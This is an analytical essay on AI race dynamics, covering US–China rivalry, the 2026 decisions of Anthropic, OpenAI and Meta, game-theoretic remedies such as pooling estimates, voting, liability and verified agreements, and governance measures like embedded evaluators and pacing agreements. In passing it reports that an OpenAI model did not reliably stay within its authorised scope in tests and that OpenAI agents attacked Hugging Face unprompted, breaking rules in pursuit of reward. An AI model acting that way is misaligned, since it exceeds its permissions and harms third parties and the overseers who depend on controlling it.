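Rotblat misjudged his rival, and some researchers think Americans are making a similar mistake about China and AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort doesn't make it a chess tournament. Similarly, many people building AI as fast as they can doesn't show that speed is their best strategy, even if they are selfish.

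The title refers to a second image, in which several cities are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, hurrying to do so before their enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or hostile soldiers, so seeing another city haul one in is a poor reason to want one. Grace worries about the distinction because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination with rivals they assume won't change course.

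Her distinction matters for the second test, which concerns what an actor would actually gain. Fast work, large budgets and talk of winning are evidence that people are racing, but much weaker evidence that there is a prize. If there is no prize, the racers have misjudged their own payoffs, and accurate information about the prize and the rival could stop them.

Grace's image works better for governments that hope to control a superintelligence than for companies. A company can earn a great deal from today's models before anybody finds out what is inside the horse, so it may have a real commercial reason to hurry even if the horse is full of soldiers.

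The dispute over the United States and China is more empirical. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk and governance, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing but China is not. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has also repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for instance by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be unusual for a country in a race.

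One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors gives more of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, concentrates on spreading applications through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The latest Five-Year Plan refers only to exploring ways to develop general AI. The Chinese government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which the co-author considers necessary for a serious state programme. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and public offering, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

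American companies also had reasons to promote the story. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill on safety testing by warning that it would let China take the lead.

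The claim that there is a race may be true even if it serves the people who make it, and not everyone who takes the rivalry seriously stands to gain from it. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as close behind their American rivals and well placed to follow them to superintelligence. Its author nevertheless rejects the idea of a race with a clear finish line, because he doubts that the first to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage.

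Some arguments for racing don't depend on what China is doing now. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong post, describes a "race thesis", which holds that the best way for the United States to ensure that its values dominate in the future is to build AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage. The thesis is meant to hold even if the attempt provokes hostile reactions from rivals or allies. Anyone who accepts it will want the United States to build such AI whether or not another country is trying to.

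The evidence about Chinese plans therefore bears mainly on the third test. If China is not trying to build superintelligence, the United States has less to fear from holding back. But a slow rival doesn't make being first less valuable, and might make it easier. To show there is no race, Ó hÉigeartaigh's side would also have to show that being first is worth little, as the Lowy commentary and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. Public plans are also limited evidence of what a government does in secret, though a large concentration of computing power would be harder to hide than a change of strategy.

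A mistaken belief in a race can create a real problem of distrust. Transformer reports on a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the American government published an AI plan whose first line describes a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people arguing for safety measures in China. If they lose the argument and China speeds up, correcting the American mistake will no longer be enough, because the fear of a race will have become reasonable.

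### Three company decisions in 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that American companies are racing is easier to believe, because they compete openly for customers and investment. But not all of their decisions in 2026 look like moves in a race.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least protected developers "would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation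 has not yet arisen. The version that took effect in July keeps the explanation almost word for word.

Most of this fits distrust. Anthropic says it will keep to its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which is close to the definition of assurance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave *Time* a similar reason. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

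Another part of the change fits the race better. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a pure problem of trust it makes no difference who is ahead, whereas in the race model a large lead lets the leader take full precautions without being overtaken. But a company with no wish to win could attach the same condition to its promise, because a pause by the leader delays the arrival of the most dangerous models, while a pause by a developer in the middle of the pack may delay nothing.

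Anthropic's argument also needs more than the fact that risk depends on several developers. If each developer adds its own share of risk, one that pauses lowers the total even when the others continue. A pause makes the world less safe only if losing a careful developer at the frontier does more harm than its own models would have done. Anthropic may be right that this condition holds, but it has a private stake in the conclusion. A company that believed the argument and one that only wanted to stay in business could publish the same policy, so the second test can't distinguish them if the policy is the only evidence.

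Anthropic also notes in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Even if every company promised the same care, the one with the most optimistic assessment could still go ahead with a dangerous model in good faith.

The old promise may have been less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic's behaviour will be a better test if it has a clear lead or its main competitors verifiably slow down, because distrust would then no longer explain carrying on as before.

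OpenAI's decision in September came closer to restraint without assurance. Reuters reported that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's competitors continued. Two days after the news broke, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google.

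This suggests that information matters even between fierce competitors. OpenAI had planned a release, learned something unfavourable about the model and changed its mind, so the first test seems to have a clear answer, at least here. A more accurate estimate of the model's reliability prevented a release that an error would have led to. If being first had been worth more to OpenAI than any harm the model might do, what it learned would not have changed its decision.

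But we can't conclude that OpenAI was putting the common good first. A model that exceeds its authority can damage its own developer and its customers, so releasing it may have been against OpenAI's own interests. OpenAI had reason to take that danger seriously because its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite the company's report on the attack as part of the evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI also gave up less by waiting because it could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra. And holding back a public release is a limited form of restraint if the company continues to develop the model or its successors. The decision shows that competitive pressure was weaker than the reasons against release in this case. It would be more impressive if OpenAI did the same when it had no comparable product on the market.

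Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead implied that month that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can judge its own models and wait when it needs to, without any promise from the others.

Distrust doesn't explain this position well. A distrustful actor wants everyone to slow down and fears only that some won't, whereas Zuckerberg doesn't appear to want a general slowdown even if everyone takes part. One possible explanation is that he honestly thinks the dangers are modest enough for separate companies to manage. If he is right, there is no failure to explain. But his proposal leaves every company to act on its own estimate, so the curse applies directly if he is wrong.

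The other possibility is a race. Rendall and colleagues quote an August essay in which Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and he had already told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A slowdown could also deprive Meta of the chance to catch up with any company ahead of it. These statements show that he considers the rivalry important, but not whether it also affects his view of the danger. Meta's delay is somewhat better evidence than anything he has said, though its value depends on what the company gave up by waiting. A delay of a few weeks with no competitor close behind would mean little. If Meta had let a rival take customers while it fixed a fault that outsiders could confirm, the delay would be a good reason to believe that its judgement of risk can outweigh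 its wish to win.

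## Why a cure for one structure can fail in another

The right remedy depends on why a laboratory releases a dangerous model. If Meta releases one because it honestly thinks the dangers are modest, it might change its mind after seeing other laboratories' test results. But if it is trying to catch up with those laboratories, it may only learn from the same results how far behind it is.

The earlier examples with five actors are the baselines for comparing six remedies. In the honest-error case, with a true value of −1 and the usual errors, at least one actor goes ahead with the harmful initiative 57.8% of the time. In a race with full enmity (e = 1), μ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the risk of disaster is 80%. In the assurance game, joint restraint is worth 10, proceeding 4 and lone restraint 0, so an actor must be 79.5% confident that each of the other four will hold back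 before it does the same. These figures measure different things, so each should be compared only with its own value after a remedy.

### Information about danger, capability and intentions

A laboratory that promises to be more open could mean that it will tell other laboratories how dangerous its models seem, how capable they are, or what it plans to do next.

Sharing information about danger is the most direct cure for honest mistakes. If the five actors average their estimates before deciding, the risk falls from 57.8% to 1.3%. Bostrom and colleagues treat shared deliberation as a first line of defence but list several obstacles. Communication takes time and money, the actors may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after the same briefing. Sometimes the disputed initiative is itself a disclosure, as when scientists have accidentally made a virus more dangerous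 and must decide whether to tell anyone.

In the race model, the teams already know the danger, so pooling their estimates changes nothing. Real racers may not know it, so pooling could change their choices, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the race. In the RAND example, raising both countries' estimates of the harm from acceleration from 1 to 4 would turn the race into a problem of distrust, and they might still accelerate. If the danger turned out to be smaller than a country had feared, racing would look more attractive to it.

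Publishing capabilities usually makes the race worse. In the five-team example, it raises the risk from 80% to 83%. Where skill counts for more (μ = 5), Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of zero if no team knows any capability and 39% if every team knows them all. Under the curse, the same information can help, because an actor needs to know how many others could act to judge how cautious to be.

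Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more when enmity is low and skill counts for little, and otherwise keep what they know secret. They add in a note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams may need to reach an agreement. Secrecy meant to make a race less intense could therefore leave the teams distrusting one another.

Information about intentions matters most when distrust is the cause. In that case, an actor that learns for certain that the other four will hold back will hold back too, even if it learns nothing new about the danger. A racer with the same information still prefers to proceed. A well-meaning actor inclined to go ahead may treat the others' restraint as evidence of danger, but only if they decided on the merits. If they are holding back because they ran out of money, it learns nothing about the model.

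Information about a model's danger is hard to separate from information about its capability in practice. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks measures both. Laboratories could instead give their assessments to an outside body that publishes only the average estimate of harm, so that they benefit from pooling without learning who is ahead. But they would have to trust that body with their secrets, and an average would not show them which laboratory had the best evidence.

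### Voting and a higher bar

Averaging requires everyone to put the value of an initiative on the same scale, which is difficult for something like releasing a model. A vote needs only a yes or a no from each actor. If the five well-meaning actors obey a majority vote, a harmful initiative goes ahead only when at least three of them misjudge it, which happens 3.1% of the time. This is a little worse than averaging because a vote ignores how strongly each actor supports or opposes the initiative. A good initiative (V = +1) passes 96.9% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* also concludes that even rational altruists would do far better with a majority vote than by acting separately.

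Even an arbitrary rule would help. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a norm that only the tallest person able to act may decide, which lowers the risk to 15.9%, the same as for a lone actor. They don't expect anyone to adopt this norm, and it offers no protection against the tallest person's mistakes. They also suggest an imaginary vote, in which an actor goes ahead only if it thinks a majority would approve. This requires no communication, but it works well only if the most optimistic actor realises it is unusually optimistic.

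Actors that cannot communicate can also require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before they act. Like the researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper, each has to allow for what the others' restraint would imply about that value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best common threshold when good and bad initiatives are equally common and their true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If the true value is −1, a threshold of 1 means that an actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than +2, which lowers the risk that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 49.9% to 8.8%. The higher threshold also makes them miss some good opportunities. If the true value is +1, the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead falls from 99.9% to 93.8%.

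Well-meaning actors have no reason to break the best rule they could all follow. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves this for identical altruists who cannot communicate.

Racers have a reason to break a shared rule. In the five-team race, every team would vote for full precautions, because its average payoff would rise from 0.04 to 0.2. But as in the two-team race, each could then gain by cutting its own precautions slightly, so all five would break the rule they had voted for. A team that had voted against the rule and lost would have the same reason to ignore it, and would find it easier to win if the others obeyed. Holding oneself to a higher standard doesn't help much either, because a team that took full precautions while the other four stayed at their equilibrium level of 0.2 would win fewer than 1 race in 10,000.

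Distrustful actors would also vote for restraint, and the vote might reassure them. But a single holdout harms them more than it harms actors who make honest mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to act whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding the fifth nation from the vote might be fairer and might encourage nations to comply.

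If the fifth nation instead always follows its own estimate, the risk rises from 3.1% to 17.0%. This is still far below 57.8%, because the nation defies the majority only when it misjudges the initiative. In a weakest-link problem, a nation can judge the danger correctly and still proceed because it distrusts the others. The other four then get 0 instead of 4 for their restraint, so once they expect this, they stop obeying the vote too.

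Bostrom and colleagues also recommend deferring to existing laws and customs that discourage lone action. National laws may only move the problem to the level of nations, since the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Where no suitable institution exists, actors can create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. Some of these scientists presumably wanted to publish first, so competition doesn't always defeat an agreement. But they had to wait less than a year, and they expected to resume their research.

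### Penalties and shared prizes

Racers break agreements because they benefit from doing so, so a remedy has to change what they gain or lose. Sharing the prize lowers enmity directly. If the winner of the five-team race keeps a third of the prize and each of the others gets a sixth, losing is worth half as much as winning, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. The risk reaches zero only when enmity falls to 0.2, with the winner keeping about 24% and each of the others getting 19%. A laboratory that expected to win would have little reason to agree to such an equal division, and some prizes, such as military supremacy, are hard to divide.

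Liability also lowers enmity in the sense the model uses, because losing to a rival now looks better next to causing a disaster. To see how much this helps, suppose that a winner whose AI causes a disaster must pay L, measured in units of the prize. (This is a simple extension invented for illustration.) Winning instead of letting a rival win is now worth se − (1 − s)L, and each unit of safety is worth 1 + L to the winner. Setting the gain from a small cut in safety equal to the loss, as before, gives

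s = [L + μ(1 + L)/n] / (e + L),

with a maximum of 1. In the five-team example, liability equal to the prize (L = 1) raises safety from 0.2 to 0.7 and lowers the risk from 80% to 30%. The teams take full precautions if L is 4.

No company could pay four times the value of a decisive lead in AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that companies may give too little weight to the worst disasters because they cannot lose more than they can pay. Courts also cannot enforce a judgment if they do not survive the disaster. Penalties for failing to take precautions avoid both problems, since a regulator can impose them before anything goes wrong.

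Liability does less to prevent honest mistakes. An altruist already counts the harm to everyone, and if it thinks a release is safe, it doesn't expect to pay damages. A fixed charge on every release reduces the risk, but only by raising the threshold for release. A charge of 1 has the same effect as a threshold of 1, so it lowers the risk for five actors from 57.8% to 10.9% but also prevents some good releases. Sharing the prize could even increase the risk, because actors that previously had nothing to gain from a release would now receive part of the profits. If each has a private stake of 0.5, the risk rises to 84.2%.

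In the assurance game, a penalty of 4 or more for proceeding removes an actor's need for confidence in the others. Smaller penalties solve only part of the trust problem. A penalty of 3, for example, lowers the confidence an actor needs in each of the others from 79.5% to 56%. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) examines whether countries would gain by linking cooperation on trade to cooperation on a global public good, such as limiting climate change. It concludes that the link produces a coordination game at best, so each country's best choice still depends on what it expects the others to do.

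### When one careful actor withdraws

A developer worried about adding to the danger might withdraw. If one of the five well-meaning actors withdraws, the risk falls from 57.8% to 49.9%. In the race, it falls from 80% to 75% because the remaining teams become more careful. In a pure weakest-link problem, withdrawing protects nobody if another actor still proceeds.

These figures assume that the actor that leaves is like the others. A more careful actor may have added much less to the risk. If its estimates were perfectly accurate, it would never have gone ahead with the harmful initiative, and the risk would have been 49.9% whether it stayed or left. Its departure can also increase the risk if the actors pool their estimates. With four equally accurate estimates instead of five, the average is wrongly positive 2.3% of the time instead of 1.3%, and losing the most accurate of the five would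 increase the error rate more.

A visible and permanent withdrawal can do some good in a weakest-link problem by changing what the others choose. Each of the remaining four then depends on three others instead of four, so the confidence it needs in each of them falls from 79.5% to 73.7%.

### Agreements that bind only once everyone joins

An actor that will not hold back alone may still sign an agreement that takes effect only when all five have joined. If any actor refuses, the agreement binds no one, and the signatories can carry on and get 4 each. If all five sign and comply, each gets 10. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, however little an actor trusts the others to sign.

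Each actor still has to trust the other signatories to comply, which is why such an agreement needs verification. Suppose that inspections leave each actor 95% sure that any given signatory is complying. With five actors, restraint is worth 8.1 on average, which is more than 4. With twenty, it is worth 3.8, so the same inspections would not be good enough.

In a race, a signatory has a reason to cheat even if it is certain that the others will comply, because it gets 12 by proceeding alone and 10 by keeping the agreement. Verification can remove that reason if the others find out in time to respond. If they resume their own projects whenever they catch a cheater, the cheater gets 4 instead of 12, so cheating is worse on average than complying when the chance of detection is above 25%. The threat is believable because the others do better to resume than to hold back alone. But if proceeding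 alone is worth 100, the chance of detection has to be above 94%. A superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage might be worth even more, and the others might discover the cheating too late to respond.

Experience in other industries suggests that inspections work better when someone can punish violations. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* compares Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's scheme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions.

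An agreement among actors that trust each other can still fail if some of them lose much more from restraint than others. Caparrós and Finus (2016) model this case in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*. Each country decides whether to join an agreement, and the members then choose what is best for them as a group. The agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Identical countries need no agreement if they reach their best equilibrium, but unequal countries do need one, and it fails unless some members compensate others.

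In the earlier example of three laboratories with costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 per unit of effort, moving from a 50% chance of safety to 73%, the best joint result, would leave the laboratory with the highest cost 0.08 worse off. The other two would gain 0.28 between them, so they could compensate it and still be better off.

But each of the other two would prefer not to pay. If the laboratory with a cost of 0.2 stays out, the remaining pair still gains by agreeing on a 70% chance of safety, and the outsider can match their effort without contributing to the compensation. To keep all three inside, the agreement must give each at least what it would get by leaving. Those amounts add up to 1.158, but the agreement produces only 1.143. An agreement of all three therefore fails the stability test of Caparrós and Finus, although one between two of them can last. They find that with other kinds of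 inequality even an agreement of all countries can be stable, though these tend to be cases where cooperation adds little.

Real people may do worse than the theory predicts. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) ran an experiment in which players could form an institution. The standard theories they considered predicted that the group would always reach the best outcome. It didn't always do so, and the only model that fitted the results allowed for imperfect reasoning.

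Requiring everyone to join can also make honest error more damaging. An actor that wrongly thinks a release would benefit everyone won't want to join an agreement against it, even if the others would comply. Because any one actor can keep the agreement from taking effect, good agreements are likely to fail. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. In the earlier example of a treaty among five states, honest mistakes would block the treaty 57.8% of the time. Letting it take effect after four ratifications reduces this to 18.1%, but doesn't solve a weakest-link problem if the fifth state is still free to proceed.

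### Fewer actors

Cutting the number of actors from five to two helps in all three models. The risk from honest error falls from 57.8% to 29.2%, because a smaller group is less likely to include someone very optimistic. The risk in the race falls from 80% to 50%, because each team has a better chance of winning without taking extra risks. In the assurance game, the confidence an actor needs falls from 79.5% to 40%, because it must rely on one other actor instead of four.

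The main exception is the race described earlier in which each team knows only its own capability. In that race, having fewer teams can raise the risk.

How the number of laboratories falls also matters. If four of the five well-meaning laboratories close, the remaining one wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. If all five merge and act on the average of their estimates, the figure is 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues also favour mergers, as a way to reduce the number of competitors in a race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* quotes a similar promise OpenAI made in 2018, to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. In the race model, turning two competitors into one would remove the race. But OpenAI would first have to judge whether the other project was safe, and it could make an honest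 mistake.

Having fewer actors has drawbacks that these models leave out. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues warn that helping groups coordinate can strengthen those that are already powerful, such as mafia bosses who run a criminal cartel. Customers also benefit from some competition between companies, such as price wars. *The Role of Cooperation* therefore recommends that AI companies cooperate on safety while continuing to compete in other ways. This could calm a race without reducing the number of developers.

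The table compares the remedies, using the same examples with five actors.

| Remedy | Honest error: chance of a harmful initiative (57.8% without a remedy) | Race: risk of disaster (80% without a remedy) | Weakest link: confidence needed in each other actor (79.5% without a remedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling estimates of the danger | 1.3% | 80%, since the teams already know the danger | 79.5%, for the same reason |
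| Publishing capabilities | No direct effect | 83% | No direct effect |
| Majority vote | 3.1% if all obey | 80%, since every team has a reason to disobey | 79.5%, though the vote may increase trust |
| Penalties | 10.9% with a charge of 1 on every release | 30% if liability equals the prize | 56% with a penalty of 3 for proceeding |
| Sharing the prize | Can rise | 0% if the shares are almost equal | No effect unless it changes the payoffs for restraint or proceeding |
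| One actor withdraws | 49.9% | 75% | 73.7% for the others if the withdrawal is permanent; no protection if another proceeds |
| A verified agreement that needs all five | No help to an actor that wrongly favours a release; a good agreement fails 57.8% of the time | Helps only if the others can detect and punish cheating | None needed to sign, but some needed to comply |
| Two actors instead of five | 29.2% | 50% | 40% |

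### Conditions that make cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists five conditions that make it easier for AI developers to cooperate, which here means developing AI responsibly. "High trust" means confidence that others will cooperate. "Shared upside" means a large gain if everyone cooperates, and "shared downside" means a large loss if nobody does. "Low exposure" means a developer loses little by being careful alone, and "low advantage" means it gains little by exploiting other developers' care.

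In the assurance game, each of two laboratories needs to be at least 40% confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. In the race version, where proceeding alone is worth 12, no amount of confidence is enough. To show which structure each condition addresses, the table gives the result of changing one payoff by 3 points in favor of holding back.

| Condition | Change in payoff | Confidence needed in the assurance game | Confidence needed in the race |
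|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | None | 40% | No amount is enough |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint rises from 10 to 13 | 31% | 80% |
| Low exposure | Lone restraint rises from 0 to 3 | 14% | No amount is enough |
| Low advantage | Proceeding alone falls by 3 | 31% | 80% |
| Shared downside | Proceeding together falls from 4 to 1 | 14% | No amount is enough |

All five conditions help with distrust, but only shared upside and low advantage can make joint restraint stable in a race, because the others change neither the payoff for joint restraint nor the payoff for proceeding alone. Even with those two conditions, the laboratories need a lot of trust, because they have moved from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, or stag hunt. *The Role of Cooperation* states in a note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve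 a stag hunt also solve a prisoner's dilemma. Somebody unsure whether two developers are racing or merely distrustful would therefore do better to start with the payoffs than with trust alone.

This advice doesn't apply to the curse. Even if five laboratories trusted each other completely and had nothing to gain by going first, one would still wrongly release a harmful model 57.8% of the time. *The Role of Cooperation* comes closest to this problem when it notes that overconfident companies may invest too little in reducing risk, and that a company may unintentionally fail to cooperate.

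Joint safety research, one of the paper's practical proposals, could help with all three structures. Better ways to measure danger would make honest mistakes smaller, and halving the typical error lowers the risk for five actors from 57.8% to 10.9%. Research could also reduce how much precautions slow the teams down. Halving that slowdown would lower the risk in the five-team race from 80% to 60%, and a distrustful laboratory would give up less by being careful alone. But laboratories are tempted to benefit from such research without contributing to it.

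## What current AI governance measures solve and leave unsolved

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors and because in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He wants companies to keep training models but improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

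Amodei doesn't use the three models' terms, but his evaluators mainly address honest error, coordination among companies addresses the race, and a global agreement addresses the weakest link. Most other measures from 2025 and 2026 also address mainly one of these problems. These measures vary widely in how well they work when someone doesn't take part.

### Evaluators and audits

Under Amodei's proposal, each company would give an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares this with the supervisors that sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook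 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

An evaluator gives a laboratory a second estimate of the danger. If each of the five well-meaning laboratories averages its own estimate with that of a separate, equally accurate evaluator, the chance that at least one wrongly releases its model falls from 57.8% to 33.6%. If only two of the five admit evaluators, it falls to 49.4%. Evaluators who could block a release would reduce the risk further. If every release required positive estimates from both the laboratory and its evaluator, the risk would be 12%, although each laboratory would then release a good model (V = +1) only 71% of the time instead of 84%. Amodei's September proposal has evaluators check and report, but does not give them a veto.

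These figures assume that the evaluators see what the laboratory sees and make independent mistakes, and both assumptions are doubtful. Amodei (2026) reported in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but says that laboratories have not granted full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may come to share its client's optimism, and averaging their judgments doesn't remove a bias they share.

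Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual independent audits. A legal requirement can cover developers that would never volunteer, but a laboratory can train and release several models between audits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, proposes regular risk reports and independent evaluators in addition to the test summaries and safety frameworks that California and New York already require.

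Auditors can also miss a mistake when the paperwork is in order. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers make decisions under growing time pressure and increasingly use AI to write the supporting documents, so a safety report may no longer show that anyone understands the risk. Mowshowitz worries instead that a company could write a report that satisfies the rules but reveals little. Better auditing might correct an honest misunderstanding, but a company in Mowshowitz's scenario would be hiding what it knows.

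Evaluators do little to stop a company that understands the danger and expects to gain by going ahead. Amodei also wants them to verify any promise to slow down, which could help companies that distrust each other, but someone has to make such a promise first.

### Slowing down together

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. As Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for mechanisms to use later, not for a slowdown now. Their reason, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The letter does not bind the signatories' employers or anyone else.

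The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the case for the letter as the claim that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same point about laboratories and calls it a prisoner's dilemma. The problem could equally be distrust, since neither the letter nor the coverage establishes what a company would do if the others had already slowed down. The tools the employees want would be enough for companies that would gladly stop together, but companies that would use the others' restraint to get ahead would also need to face penalties.

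Amodei's proposal for coordination among companies is more specific. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how it might work. If a model showed a dangerous ability, such as breaking into software without human help at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass particular safety checks before continuing. Companies could also limit their computing power, the kinds of training they run, or their use of AI to improve AI. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett made a similar proposal in *Coordinated pausing*, in which developers would evaluate their models for dangerous abilities and pause together when a model fails.

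The effect of an agreement between companies depends on what they agree to limit. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from its misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

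Such an agreement leaves out companies that won't sign and countries that Amodei's proposal doesn't cover. Even among signatories, it needs a penalty for cheating, and private companies have few ways to impose one. They could normally sue anyone who broke a contract, but courts don't enforce illegal contracts.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. If competitors agree only to restrict production, the agreement is illegal without further inquiry, and a safety justification is unlikely to save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. Courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as the first kind.

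Sharing safety test results with a competitor differs from agreeing with it on when to train the next model, because companies that share results can still decide for themselves what to do. Holland & Knight think a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down collectively. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, several experts point to an earlier statement by the American authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, likewise saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

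The law therefore restricts the remedy for a race most and the remedy for honest error least, with the remedy for distrust somewhere between. A company that needs assurance wants to know its rivals' plans, but these are commercially sensitive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the exchange of such information among the antitrust concerns. Embedded evaluators may avoid this problem because, as Holland & Knight note, they require no coordination between competitors. If each company set its own limits and let its evaluator announce whether it was keeping to them, the others could gain some assurance without making an agreement.

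Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services have sued the companies, accusing them of agreeing to slow down and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. Much of their case rests on the day when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other companies publicly supported it. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Public support for an idea seems weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed limit on training would be, but the lawsuit shows why a cautious company might avoid even discussing one. Felstead argues more generally that the possibility of antitrust action can deter useful cooperation even when fear of it has little legal basis.

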